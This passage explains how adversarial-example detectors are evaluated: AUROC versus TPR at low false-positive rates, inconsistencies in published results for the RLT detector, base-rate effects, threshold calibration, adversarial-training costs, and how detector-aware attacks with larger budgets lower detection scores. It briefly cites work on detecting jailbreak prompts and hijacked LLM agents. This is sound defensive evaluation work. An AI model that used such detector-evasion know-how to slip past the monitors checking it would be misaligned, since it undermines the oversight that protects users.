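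If the attacked image at 0.5 had scored 0.6 instead, it would have scored higher than the clean image in three pairs and tied in one, and the AUROC would have been 14.5/16, or about 0.906.

Ten thousand images of each kind make 100 million pairs, but a computer can count the wins by sorting. It ranks all the scores from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks of the attacked images, and subtracts the smallest possible total. In the example, the attacked images have ranks 4, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 24. The smallest possible total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, which leaves 14 wins.

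AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, and an attacked image that outscores a clean one by 0.001 counts as much as one that does so by 0.8. AUROC also doesn't indicate where to set the threshold. In the example, a threshold that causes no false alarms detects only half the attacks, and one that detects all of them flags a quarter of the clean images.

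### One AUROC, several detectors

Detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently at a low FPR. Each of these three invented detectors has an AUROC of 0.95:

| How the attacked images score | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 95% above every clean image, 5% below every clean image | 95% | 95% |
| Half above every clean image, half above exactly 90% of them | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly across the top tenth of the clean scores | 10% | 50% |

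The detectors make the same number of ranking errors, but in different parts of the score range. At a low FPR, the threshold is among the scores of the few highest-scoring clean images, so the errors that matter are attacked images that score below them.

This reasoning leads to a minimum TPR for any given AUROC. Let A be the AUROC, and let t be the TPR at a threshold with an FPR of a. Every missed attacked image scores at or below the threshold, and so below every flagged clean image. It therefore loses at least a share a of its pairs. The missed images make up a share 1 − t of all attacked images, so the detector loses at least (1 − t) × a of all pairs. The share it loses in total is 1 − A, so (1 − t) × a can't exceed 1 − A. Rearranging gives

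t ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/a

When the right-hand side is negative, the guaranteed TPR is zero. In the four-image example, the TPR exactly equals the guaranteed minimum. With an AUROC of 0.875 and an FPR of 25%, the formula gives 1 − 0.125/0.25 = 50%, which is the TPR at a threshold just below 0.6.

An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees a TPR of at least 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80% at an FPR of 5%. The TPR could still be zero at an FPR of 1%, or at an FPR of 5% if the AUROC were 0.95.

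A common textbook model gives a less pessimistic estimate. It assumes that the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of the same width, with a standard deviation of 1 and means that lie d apart. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean score then has a standard deviation of √2, which leads to

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and TPR = Φ(d − z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The threshold z is 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average for an FPR of 5%, and 2.326 for an FPR of 1%. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d = 2.326. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold then equals the average attacked score, so the detector misses half the attacks.

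| AUROC | Guaranteed TPR at 5% FPR | Model TPR at 5% FPR | Guaranteed TPR at 1% FPR | Model TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 57% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 99.7% | 90% | 98% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a detector can do better or worse than the model predicts. But the table shows how much remains uncertain about a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, and why an increase from 0.99 to 0.999 matters more than it may seem.

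Yun and colleagues measured seven points on the ROC curve of RLT, their combined detector, under FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The TPR was 95.4% at an FPR of 10%, 86.8% at 5% and 57.7% at 1%, and they also give it at four higher FPRs, up to 30%. Because the curve never falls, the TPR between two measured points must lie between their values. The seven points therefore put the AUROC between about 0.960 and 0.986. Even with an AUROC that high, RLT missed 42.3% of attacks at an FPR of 1%.

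The same pattern appears in jailbreak detection, which looks for prompts that trick a chatbot into giving answers it should refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.962 but a TPR of 41.6% at an FPR of 1%. It distinguishes two reasons for a low TPR. In a ranking failure, attacks don't generally score higher than harmless prompts. In an operating-point failure, they do, but their scores are still below the threshold needed to keep the FPR low. One detector had an AUROC above 0.90 on one family of attacks but caught few of them at an FPR of 5%, which is possible under the formula above.

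Distinguishing a ranking failure from an operating-point failure helps a developer decide what to fix. A ranking failure needs a better score. For an operating-point failure, it makes sense to look first at the few harmless inputs that score highest, because they force the threshold up.

### Two AutoAttack results that don't fit together

The guaranteed minimum is also a useful check on published results. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.99% for RLT under AutoAttack. In a separate table, they report its TPR under AutoAttack at 8/255:

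| FPR | Least TPR with an AUROC of 0.9999 | Reported TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.80% | 88.86% |
| 10% | 99.90% | 89.90% |
| 25% | 99.96% | 91.88% |
| 50% | 99.98% | 93.87% |

All four reported values are well below the minimum. The reported values also limit how high the AUROC can be. Giving each part of the curve the greatest height it could have yields

0.05 × 0.8886 + 0.05 × 0.8990 + 0.15 × 0.9188 + 0.25 × 0.9387 + 0.50 × 1 ≈ 0.962

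An AUROC of 0.9999 means the detector ranks one pair in 10,000 wrongly. At 0.962, it ranks about 380 in 10,000 wrongly. That gap is too large to be a rounding difference, so the two results can't come from the same set of scores.

The stated settings don't account for the gap either, and Yun and colleagues don't explain it. Both tables use CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110 classifier and RLT, and the summary of attack settings lists the standard version of AutoAttack at 8/255 for the main comparison too. The main table gives averages over five runs, while the TPR table gives single values with no measure of spread.

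FGSM shows a similar gap, but its budget differs between the two tables. Its AUROC of 99.85% in the main comparison guarantees a TPR of at least 97% at an FPR of 5%, while the TPR table gives 84.8%. The main comparison used the larger budget of 0.05, so the two results describe different attacks. PGD's budget also differs between the tables, but its TPR of 99.27% at an FPR of 5% shows no such gap.

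Small differences between tables are normal. For example, another table gives FGSM's TPR at the same budget and FPR as 86.8% instead of 84.8%. But the gap for AutoAttack is about eleven points at an FPR of 5%, and every AutoAttack image that RLT missed had a wrong label. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 88.9% is the safer figure for the share of AutoAttack images RLT catches at that FPR.

### Which images count

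A tester can change the AUROC without changing the detector by choosing which images to include in the calculation. Suppose that, in the four-image example, the attack that scored 0.4 failed, so the classifier still gave the right label, and that the classifier mislabelled the clean image that scored 0.6.

| Images counted as attacked | Images counted as clean | Pairs won | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
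| all four | all four | 14 of 16 | 0.875 |
| three, without the failed attack | all four | 11 of 12 | 0.917 |
| three, without the failed attack | all four, plus the failed attack | 14 of 15 | 0.933 |
| all four | three, without the mislabelled image | 12 of 12 | 1.000 |

Someone who wants to know whether the detector picks up tampering will count failed attacks as attacked images, but someone who cares about harm may leave them out because they do none.

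Failed attacks are common when the attack is weak. Osakabe and colleagues detect attacks by comparing the outputs of two classifiers, an ordinary one and one designed to resist attacks. They expect the two to agree on clean images and disagree on attacked ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their detector's AUROC was 1.000 under PGD but 0.805 under FGSM. The ordinary classifier still labelled 55.7% of the images correctly under FGSM, and these counted as positives along with every other attacked image.

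Osakabe and colleagues attribute the low score to the weakness of FGSM, since an image that fools neither classifier causes little disagreement. The detector could rank every image that fooled the ordinary classifier above every clean one and still have an overall AUROC of 0.805, if its AUROC on the other attacked images were 0.65. They don't report the two groups separately, so the detector may also have missed images that fooled the classifier.

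The published figures for RLT can be used to estimate the TPR for successful attacks alone. Yun and colleagues count all attacked images in the TPR, including those the classifier still labelled correctly. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the TPR was 90.5% at an FPR of 5%, and the classifier labelled 47.2% of the attacked images correctly. System robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system either flags or labels correctly, was 96.1%. Subtracting 47.2 from 96.1 gives the share that were both mislabelled and flagged, which is 49.0% using the unrounded values. Since 52.8% of the attacked images were mislabelled, the TPR among mislabelled images was 92.7%. The same calculation raises the TPR for FGSM from 84.8% to 87.6%.

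Some researchers use failed attacks as negatives, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) does in testing detectors that flag AI agents following an attacker's instructions. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of successful attacks, one detector flagged 21.8% of failed attacks and 11.8% of harmless cases. Including failed attacks among the negatives therefore raises this detector's FPR, though its TPR would fall if they were counted as positives instead.

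Misclassified clean images matter for a similar reason. The classifier is often unsure about them, and several kinds of detector treat uncertainty as a sign of attack. The ResNet-110 classifier that Yun and colleagues use classifies 92.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it misclassifies about 750 of the 10,000 test images. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.999 against correctly classified clean images and 0.80 against misclassified ones. The AUROC over all clean images is then 0.984, and leaving out the misclassified ones raises it to 0.999.

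A tester may unintentionally leave out clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Attacking such images achieves little, so the tester may attack only correctly classified images and then use the same images as the clean set. In use, the system also receives clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and it flags some of them. Rejecting these images may help the user, but an FPR that leaves them out still understates how many clean images the system will reject.

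Researchers also differ on whether to include images the classifier already gets wrong when they calculate an attack's success rate. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, count an attack as a success only if the classifier labels the clean image correctly and the attacked image incorrectly, and the detector accepts the attacked image. They divide the number of successes by the number of test images, including those the classifier already gets wrong, which lowers the success rate because those images can't count as successes. Yun and colleagues leave such images out of the total in their detector-aware tests. If 20 attacks succeed on 100 images and the classifier had mislabelled 8 of the clean images, the success rate is 20% by the first rule and 21.7% (20 of 92) by the second.

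### Which class counts as positive

AUROC stays the same if a tester treats clean images as the positives and also reverses the score. The chance that an attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one equals the chance that the clean image gets a higher normality score. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023), for instance, describes AUROC as the probability that a clean example scores higher than an attacked one. If the tester swaps the classes without reversing the score, an AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.05.

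Measures at a fixed rate depend on which images are treated as positives. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) explains that many researchers report the false positive rate (FPR) at a true positive rate of 95%, or the true negative rate (1 − FPR) instead. If attacked images are the positives, the tester sets the threshold to catch 95% of attacks and reports the share of clean images flagged. If clean images are the positives, the tester sets the threshold to accept 95% of clean images and reports the share of attacked images the detector accepts.

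Under AutoAttack, RLT's FPR at 95% TPR depends heavily on which images count as positives. It is 11.1% if clean images are the positives, because RLT misses 11.1% of attacks when it flags 5% of clean images. It is more than 50% if attacked images are the positives, because RLT catches only 93.87% of attacks even when it flags half of all clean images.

Researchers often follow earlier papers in choosing which class to treat as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats unfamiliar inputs as the positives because the methods it compares against do so. Definitions of metrics can vary too. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) describes the TPR as the share of flagged texts that are attacks, which is usually called precision.

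### Several attacks in one number

Many papers test a detector against several attacks, and averaging the results can hide large differences between them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that one detector, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier, had an AUROC of 0.982 under PGD, 0.972 under AutoAttack, 0.888 under Square and 0.880 under FGSM. The average is 0.931, which is more than 0.04 from each of the four.

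Pooling the attacked images and comparing them with a single set of clean images gives an average of the AUROCs for the individual attacks, weighted by the number of images from each attack. If PGD supplies 70% of the attacked images and the other three attacks supply 10% each, this detector's AUROC is 0.961. If FGSM and Square supply 40% each and the other two supply 10% each, it is 0.903.

The choice of attacks can change which detector performs better. Osakabe and colleagues compared their two-classifier detector with Kimin Lee's Mahalanobis detector on attacks including JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels.

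| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | JSMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 0.805 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.927 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.727 | 0.921 | 0.906 |

The two-classifier detector has the higher average over all four attacks, but the Mahalanobis detector leads 0.99 to 0.90 over FGSM and PGD alone. An average treats every attack as equally likely, but a real attacker can choose the one that the detector handles worst. The lowest value in each row therefore matters more, and a paper should report the result for every attack.

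Pooling causes a different problem when the clean images also come from several sources. Suppose that with classifier A, a detector scores clean images from 0 to 1 and attacked images from 1 to 2. With classifier B, the ranges are 10 to 11 and 11 to 12. The detector separates clean and attacked images perfectly with either classifier. When the scores are pooled, though, every attacked image from A scores lower than every clean image from B. If all the groups are the same size, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

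Scores can differ between classes in the same way. Joe and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class so that the detector flags 1% of the clean images in that class. A single AUROC over all classes would not describe this detector properly, because it compares scores across classes, while the detector compares each score only with the threshold for its class.

### AUROC or TPR at a fixed FPR

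The main argument for AUROC is that it lets researchers compare detection scores without choosing a threshold. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) avoids detection accuracy because accuracy depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the ratio of attacked to clean images. If a tester copies each clean image in the four-image example 100 times, the attacked image scores higher in 1,400 of 1,600 pairs, and the AUROC is still 0.875. Accuracy does depend on the ratio, and a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of the images are attacked. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing experiments, but most alarms can be false even with a high AUROC when attacks are rare.

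A TPR at a fixed low FPR describes a system someone might run. Half of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers thresholds that flag more than half of all clean images, and few users would accept losing the labels on that many images. As *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) notes, two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can differ greatly in quality for a user, so some researchers also report the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

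The choice of FPR matters a lot, as RLT's results under FGSM showed. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* uses 10%, but says the level should depend on how critical safety is and that the field should raise its standard over time. *Beyond AUROC* keeps 5% for comparison with earlier work and treats 1% as closer to real use.

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* instead fixes the TPR at 90% and reports the FPR. This suits a user who has decided how many attacks the system may miss, but the resulting FPR may be too high for practical use. A partial AUROC averages the TPR over a range of low FPRs, such as 0 to 5%. For the three invented detectors with an AUROC of 0.95, this average is 95%, 50% and 25%.

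Measuring performance at a low FPR requires many clean images, because the result depends on only a few of the highest clean scores. Yun and colleagues repeatedly set a threshold for a 5% FPR using a random sample of clean images, then measured the actual FPR on other images. With samples of 100, the FPR averaged 5.25%, its standard deviation was 2 percentage points, and it exceeded 8% in the worst runs. With samples of 2,500, the standard deviation was 0.25 percentage points.

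Their rule for setting the threshold needs at least 99 clean images for an FPR of 1%, and with fewer it flags nothing. Some text-detection researchers report the TPR at an FPR of one in a million. The same rule would need about a million clean images for that, a hundred times as many as the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set contains.

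## What detection costs in clean accuracy

A detector with an FPR of 5% makes the system withhold its label on one clean image in twenty. Some of those labels would have been wrong, so the system usually loses correct answers on fewer than 5% of clean images. A defence can also lower clean accuracy by changing the classifier, as adversarial training does.

A detector added to an unchanged classifier has only the first of these drawbacks, and a paper may describe it as having none. Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, attached four small networks to the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier. Their system flags an image if at least two of the four classify it as adversarial. They write that it works "without compromising accuracy on clean samples" because the classifier's weights stay the same. The classifier's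 accuracy is unchanged, but the system still flagged up to 12 of 10,000 clean images, an FPR of 0.12%, which they report separately.

The difference here is tiny, but leaving the classifier's weights unchanged doesn't show how often a detector raises false alarms. A detector that flagged half of all clean images would leave the weights unchanged too. Sivamani and colleagues trained a separate set of detectors for each of four attacks. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect might run all four sets, and their false alarms could add up to as much as 0.36% on MNIST.

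### The accuracy of the whole system

System clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts. It depends on the classifier's own clean accuracy (A), the FPR (F), and the share of clean images that are both mislabelled and flagged (w). The detector flags a share F of the clean images, and w of that share had wrong labels anyway, so the system loses F − w of its correct labels:

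system clean accuracy = A − F + w

The smallest possible w is 0, when every false alarm falls on a correctly labelled image. The largest possible w is either F, when every flagged image was mislabelled, or 1 − A, when the detector flags every mislabelled image. Putting these values into the formula gives the limits:

A − F ≤ system clean accuracy ≤ the smaller of A and 1 − F

A reader can therefore work out a range for system clean accuracy from any paper that reports the classifier's accuracy and the FPR. The ordinary classifiers that Sivamani and colleagues used had a clean accuracy of 93.02% on CIFAR-10 and 99.00% on MNIST. With an FPR of 5%, the ranges would be:

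| | Classifier alone | Lowest possible for the system | Highest possible for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02% | 88.02% | 93.02% |
| MNIST | 99.00% | 94.00% | 95.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabels about 7% of clean images, so the 5% that the detector falsely flags could all be among them. On MNIST, the classifier mislabels only 1%, so at least four of the five percentage points of false alarms must be correctly classified images. The same FPR therefore tends to reduce clean accuracy more when the classifier is more accurate.

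### RLT on CIFAR-10

Yun and colleagues measured system clean accuracy directly for RLT, their combined detector. Their ResNet-110 classifier labels 92.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly on its own. The last column of the table below gives the TPR under a fixed PGD attack at 8/255.

| FPR | Lowest possible | Measured system clean accuracy | Highest possible | Points lost | TPR under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
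| 5% | 87.49% | 88.70% | 92.49% | 3.79 | 99.27% |
| 10% | 82.49% | 84.73% | 90.00% | 7.76 | 99.68% |
| 25% | 67.49% | 71.71% | 75.00% | 20.78 | 99.92% |
| 50% | 42.49% | 48.70% | 50.00% | 43.79 | 99.95% |

An FPR of 5% lowers clean accuracy by only 3.8 points because the classifier had already mislabeled some of the flagged images. Out of 10,000 clean images, the classifier labels 9,249 correctly and 751 incorrectly, and the detector flags 500. Of those 500, 379 had correct labels and 121 had wrong ones, which leaves the system with 8,870 correct labels.

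Chance explains part of this. A detector that flagged 500 images at random would include about 38 mislabelled ones and lower clean accuracy by 4.6 points. RLT flagged about three times as many mislabelled images, probably because its LT component gives higher scores to images classified with low confidence, which are more often mislabelled. These counts assume that the threshold flagged exactly 500 images. If it flagged more, the extra ones were all mislabelled, because the loss of 379 correct labels was measured.

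As the threshold falls, fewer mislabelled images are left to flag. At an FPR of 50%, RLT flags 621 of the 751 mislabelled images, along with 4,379 correctly labelled ones. Increasing the FPR from 25% to 50% lowers clean accuracy by 23 points and raises the TPR under PGD by 0.03 points.

Even raising the false positive rate from 5% to 10% isn't worthwhile against PGD, because it lowers clean accuracy by 4.0 points and raises the TPR by only 0.4. Against FGSM, the one-step attack, the same change raises the TPR by 9.3 points, from 84.8% to 94.1%. A developer who chooses the threshold using PGD alone would probably stop at 5% or below and miss at least 15% of the FGSM images.

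System clean accuracy counts a withheld label as a loss. Accuracy on accepted images, a different measure, leaves the flagged images out of the total, and it rises as the detector flags more:

| FPR | Images accepted, of 10,000 | Labelled correctly | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| no detector | 10,000 | 9,249 | 92.5% |
| 5% | 9,500 | 8,870 | 93.4% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 8,473 | 94.1% |
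| 25% | 7,500 | 7,171 | 95.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,870 | 97.4% |

The last column shows higher accuracy with the detector because the labels that the system gives to clean images are more likely to be right. But at an FPR of 50% the system labels only half of the clean images, so a paper that reports accuracy on accepted images also needs to report how many images the system accepted.

### When attacks are rare

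Test sets for detectors often contain as many attacked images as clean ones. In use, attacks may be much rarer, which lowers precision, the share of flagged images that are attacks:

precision = p × TPR / [ p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR ]

where p is the share of all inputs that are attacked. This table shows the results for 100,000 inputs with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 5%:

| Share of inputs attacked | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
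|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |

All three rows use the same detector, with the same ROC curve. A person who checks every flagged image sees about one clean image for every two attacks in the first row, and about 50 clean images for every attack in the last.

If attackers alter 1 input in 100, raising a detector's TPR from 99% to 100% leaves precision at about 17%, while cutting the FPR from 5% to 0.5% raises it to 67%. This is another reason to look at the TPR at a very low FPR.

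A developer usually has to guess how common attacks will be. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, write that adversarial examples have so far had "limited practical consequence", although they demonstrate attacks on commercial AI models.

### Choosing a threshold

Yun and colleagues turn this guess into a rule for setting the threshold. They define overall accuracy as the average of system clean accuracy (S) and system robust accuracy (R), weighted by how common attacks are:

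overall accuracy = (1 − p) × S + p × R

R is the share of attacked images that the system either flags or labels correctly. They worked through the choice for FGSM at 8/255. The table shows part of their results, plus a row for the classifier alone, calculated from their other figures.

| FPR | S | R | S × R | Overall accuracy, 1% attacked | Overall accuracy, 50% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
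| no detector | 92.49% | 25.75% | 23.82% | 91.82% | 59.12% |
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 65.55% | 91.57% | 81.60% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 81.04% | 88.56% | 90.04% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 82.28% | 84.73% | 90.93% |
| 15% | 80.34% | 98.64% | 79.25% | 80.52% | 89.49% |

For a developer who knows nothing about p, Yun and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest S × R. They prove that overall accuracy can't fall below this product, whatever p is. The highest product is 82.28%, at an FPR of 10%.

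If the developer knows that p is at most some value p′, they can add (1 − p′) × (S − R) to the guarantee wherever S is larger than R. For p′ = 1%, this raises the guarantee at an FPR of 1% to 85.69% and leaves the others unchanged. The best threshold therefore moves from an FPR of 10% to 1%.

Moving to a lower FPR makes sense, but the starting point of 10% is doubtful. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of S and R, so it can't fall below the smaller of the two, which is a stronger guarantee than their product. The smaller value is 71.43% at an FPR of 1%, 88.53% at 5% and 84.60% at 10%. Of these three rates, 5% therefore gives the best worst-case accuracy.

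Whether a 10% FPR gives the highest S × R also depends on the attack. Yun and colleagues' table covers several attacks at four FPRs (5%, 10%, 25% and 50%). The product is highest at 5% for PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and at 10% only for FGSM.

A developer who roughly knows p can skip the guarantees and compare overall accuracy directly. For FGSM, an FPR of 1% gives the highest overall accuracy of the tested thresholds when fewer than about 14% of inputs are attacked. An FPR of 5% is best between about 14% and 41%, and a higher FPR is best above that.

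If attackers alter 1% of inputs, as in the first row of the table, the classifier has a higher overall accuracy without a detector (91.82%) than with one at any listed threshold. The detector raises overall accuracy only when p exceeds about 1.6%. This is a weakness of the measure, which treats a withheld label on a clean image and a successful attack as equally bad, though anyone who installs a detector presumably thinks the attack is worse.

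How much worse it has to be can be worked out for PGD, which makes the classifier mislabel every image when there is no detector. At an FPR of 5%, RLT stops 99.27% of these attacks and costs 3.79 correct labels per 100 clean images. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| Share of inputs attacked | Successful attacks prevented | Correct labels lost | Labels lost per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 993 | 3,752 | about 4 |
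| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 3,786 | about 38 |

If attackers alter one input in a thousand, the detector is worth using at this threshold only if a successful attack does at least 38 times as much harm as a withheld correct label. That may easily be true of a system that reads road signs, but it is much less likely for one that sorts holiday photos. The detector is easier to justify if a person can quickly supply the missing label, because each false alarm then does little harm.

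### Keeping the FPR at its intended level

All these calculations assume that the detector's FPR in use equals the one the developer chose. For an FPR of 5%, Yun and colleagues' rule sets the threshold at the 4,751st of 5,000 calibration scores. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 5,001 positions before, between or after the calibration scores. The detector flags the image if its score falls in one of the top 250 positions, which has a probability of 5.0%.

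This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can differ slightly. Yun and colleagues measured a rate of 5.58% on fresh images. This is only just compatible with a true rate of 5%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.98% to 6.25%.

Errors are larger when the new images come from a different source. Yun and colleagues altered clean CIFAR-10 images in five harmless ways and applied the original threshold. They then set a new threshold for each kind of image, using clean images altered the same way.

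| Alteration | FPR with the original threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

RLT performed well under mild changes in brightness and contrast. But it flagged more than three-quarters of the pixelated images, which limited the system's clean accuracy on them to at most 21%.

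In another test, they added random noise to clean images and kept only those on which the classifier's label stayed the same. These are the FPRs for two thresholds set on clean images without noise:

| Largest change per pixel value | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% |
| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% |

Noise as large as the customary attack budget of 8/255 caused no extra false alarms, so RLT doesn't simply react to any small change in the pixels. With noise of 32/255, the FPR rose to 3.5 times its intended level at the 5% threshold and to 12 times at the 1% threshold. A developer who chose the 1% threshold because attacks are rare would lose most of the benefit of that choice.

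Recalibration brought the FPR back to about 5% in all five cases of the earlier test. For noisy or pixelated images, this requires raising the threshold, which lets more attacks through. Yun and colleagues don't give the TPR at the new thresholds, but a related analysis suggests the drop in TPR can matter. That analysis combined LT with how much a change grows between layers, on 12 combinations of dataset and network. Measuring that growth requires the clean original, so the combined score can't serve as a detector in practice.

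| Images used for calibration | FPR, cropped | FPR, flipped | FPR, noisy | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped only | 5.0% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Cropped, flipped and noisy | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 88.4% |

Calibrating on all three kinds of image removed most of the false alarms but lowered the detection rate by almost eight points. A detection rate measured with a threshold set on one narrow kind of clean image may therefore overstate performance in a system that has to accept a wider variety.

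### What adversarial training costs

The second cost comes from retraining the classifier. RobustBench lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, which here is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack (usually AutoAttack), with no detector involved. These are results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
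| Adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% |

The first two rows come from a 2020 version of RobustBench, and the last two were the top entries in April 2026. MeanSparse adds an operation inside the network. The network with MeanSparse scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowered its score to 73.10%.

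The best adversarially trained network is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, but the comparison is skewed in its favor. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width, so the leading network is more than three times as deep as the ordinary one and also wider. It was also trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. An ordinary network of that size might exceed 94.78%.

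Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked for fairer comparisons. He points out that papers on adversarial training rarely show how an ordinary network would have done, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence cost two points or ten. He took 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, and compared them with several ordinary models:

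| Models | Compared with | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 98 | the best ordinary model (99.50%) | 12.01 points |
| 96 with a match | an ordinary model of the same or a similar design | 7.59 points |
| 41 with an exact match | an ordinary model of the same design | 7.92 points |
| The 10 most robust | the best ordinary model (99.50%) | 5.85 points |

Comparing models of the same design is the best way to estimate how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, since the 12-point figure also reflects the use of older or weaker designs. More than half of the matches are only approximate, and Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources instead of training them under the same conditions. But the exact matches alone show almost the same drop as the full set, so a typical drop of seven or eight points seems reasonable.

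The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over time. Adversarially trained models published in 2020 averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, compared with 93.16% for those published in 2023 and 91.42% for 2024. Bunzel also cites theoretical work according to which some loss is unavoidable.

Neither RobustBench nor *VanillaBench* covers MNIST, so there is no similar survey for that dataset at 0.3. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 89.3% of attacked digits correctly, so its clean accuracy should be at least that high. The ordinary classifier that Sivamani and colleagues used had a clean accuracy of 99.00%, so the loss should be at most about ten points, and is probably much less.

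On CIFAR-10, the typical loss from adversarial training is about the same as RLT's 7.76-point loss at an FPR of 10%. But RLT withholds a label, so the user knows that something is missing and can ask a person or take another picture, while an adversarially trained classifier without a detector gives a wrong label with no warning. The operator of a detector can also raise the threshold later if false alarms cause too much trouble, whereas changing the accuracy of a retrained classifier means training it again.

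Robustness is harder to compare than clean accuracy. RLT's 99.68% under PGD at that FPR was measured with an attack that did not target the detector, and it counts every flagged image as a success for the defence. By contrast, the robust accuracies on RobustBench count only correctly labelled images, under attacks on the complete defence.

A developer who attaches a detector to an adversarially trained classifier loses clean accuracy to adversarial training and can lose more to the detector's false positives. At an FPR of 5% and the leading network's clean accuracy of 93.68%, the system's clean accuracy would be between 88.68% and 93.68%. At the same FPR and the average clean accuracy of Bunzel's 98 models, it would be between 82.49% and 87.49%.

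## How the attack budget changes the result

The attack budget consists of epsilon, which limits the change to each pixel value, and computation, which covers the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts.

A larger epsilon can improve or worsen a detector's results. If the attack is not designed to evade the detector, a larger change is often easier to detect, and the AUROC rises. If the attack is also designed to lower the detector's score, a larger epsilon allows more ways to do so, and the system protects fewer images.

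### Why a larger epsilon can help or hurt the detector

An invented image with only two pixel values shows both effects. The classifier mislabels the image when the first value rises by at least 2 levels out of 255. The detector's score is twice the rise in the first value, minus the rise in the second, and the threshold is 1.

The fixed attack raises the first value by the whole budget and leaves the second unchanged, because only the first affects the label. The detector-aware attack raises the first value by only 2 levels, then changes the second by the whole budget to lower the score.

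| Epsilon (out of 255) | Score under the fixed attack | Score under the detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, label still correct | no wrong label possible |
| 2 | 4, flagged | 2, flagged |
| 4 | 8, flagged | 0, accepted |
| 8 | 16, flagged | −4, accepted |

As the attack budget grows from 2 to 8 levels, the fixed attack's score quadruples. The detector stops every possible attack at 2 levels, but at 8 levels it misses one that an attacker can easily find.

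The second effect follows from how Joe and colleagues score images. They count an image as lost if any change within the budget gives it a wrong label and gets it past the detector. A budget of 8/255 allows every change that 2/255 allows, so the true success rate can't fall as epsilon grows. The measured success rate of a fixed attack can fall, because the tester scores only the one change that the attack makes.

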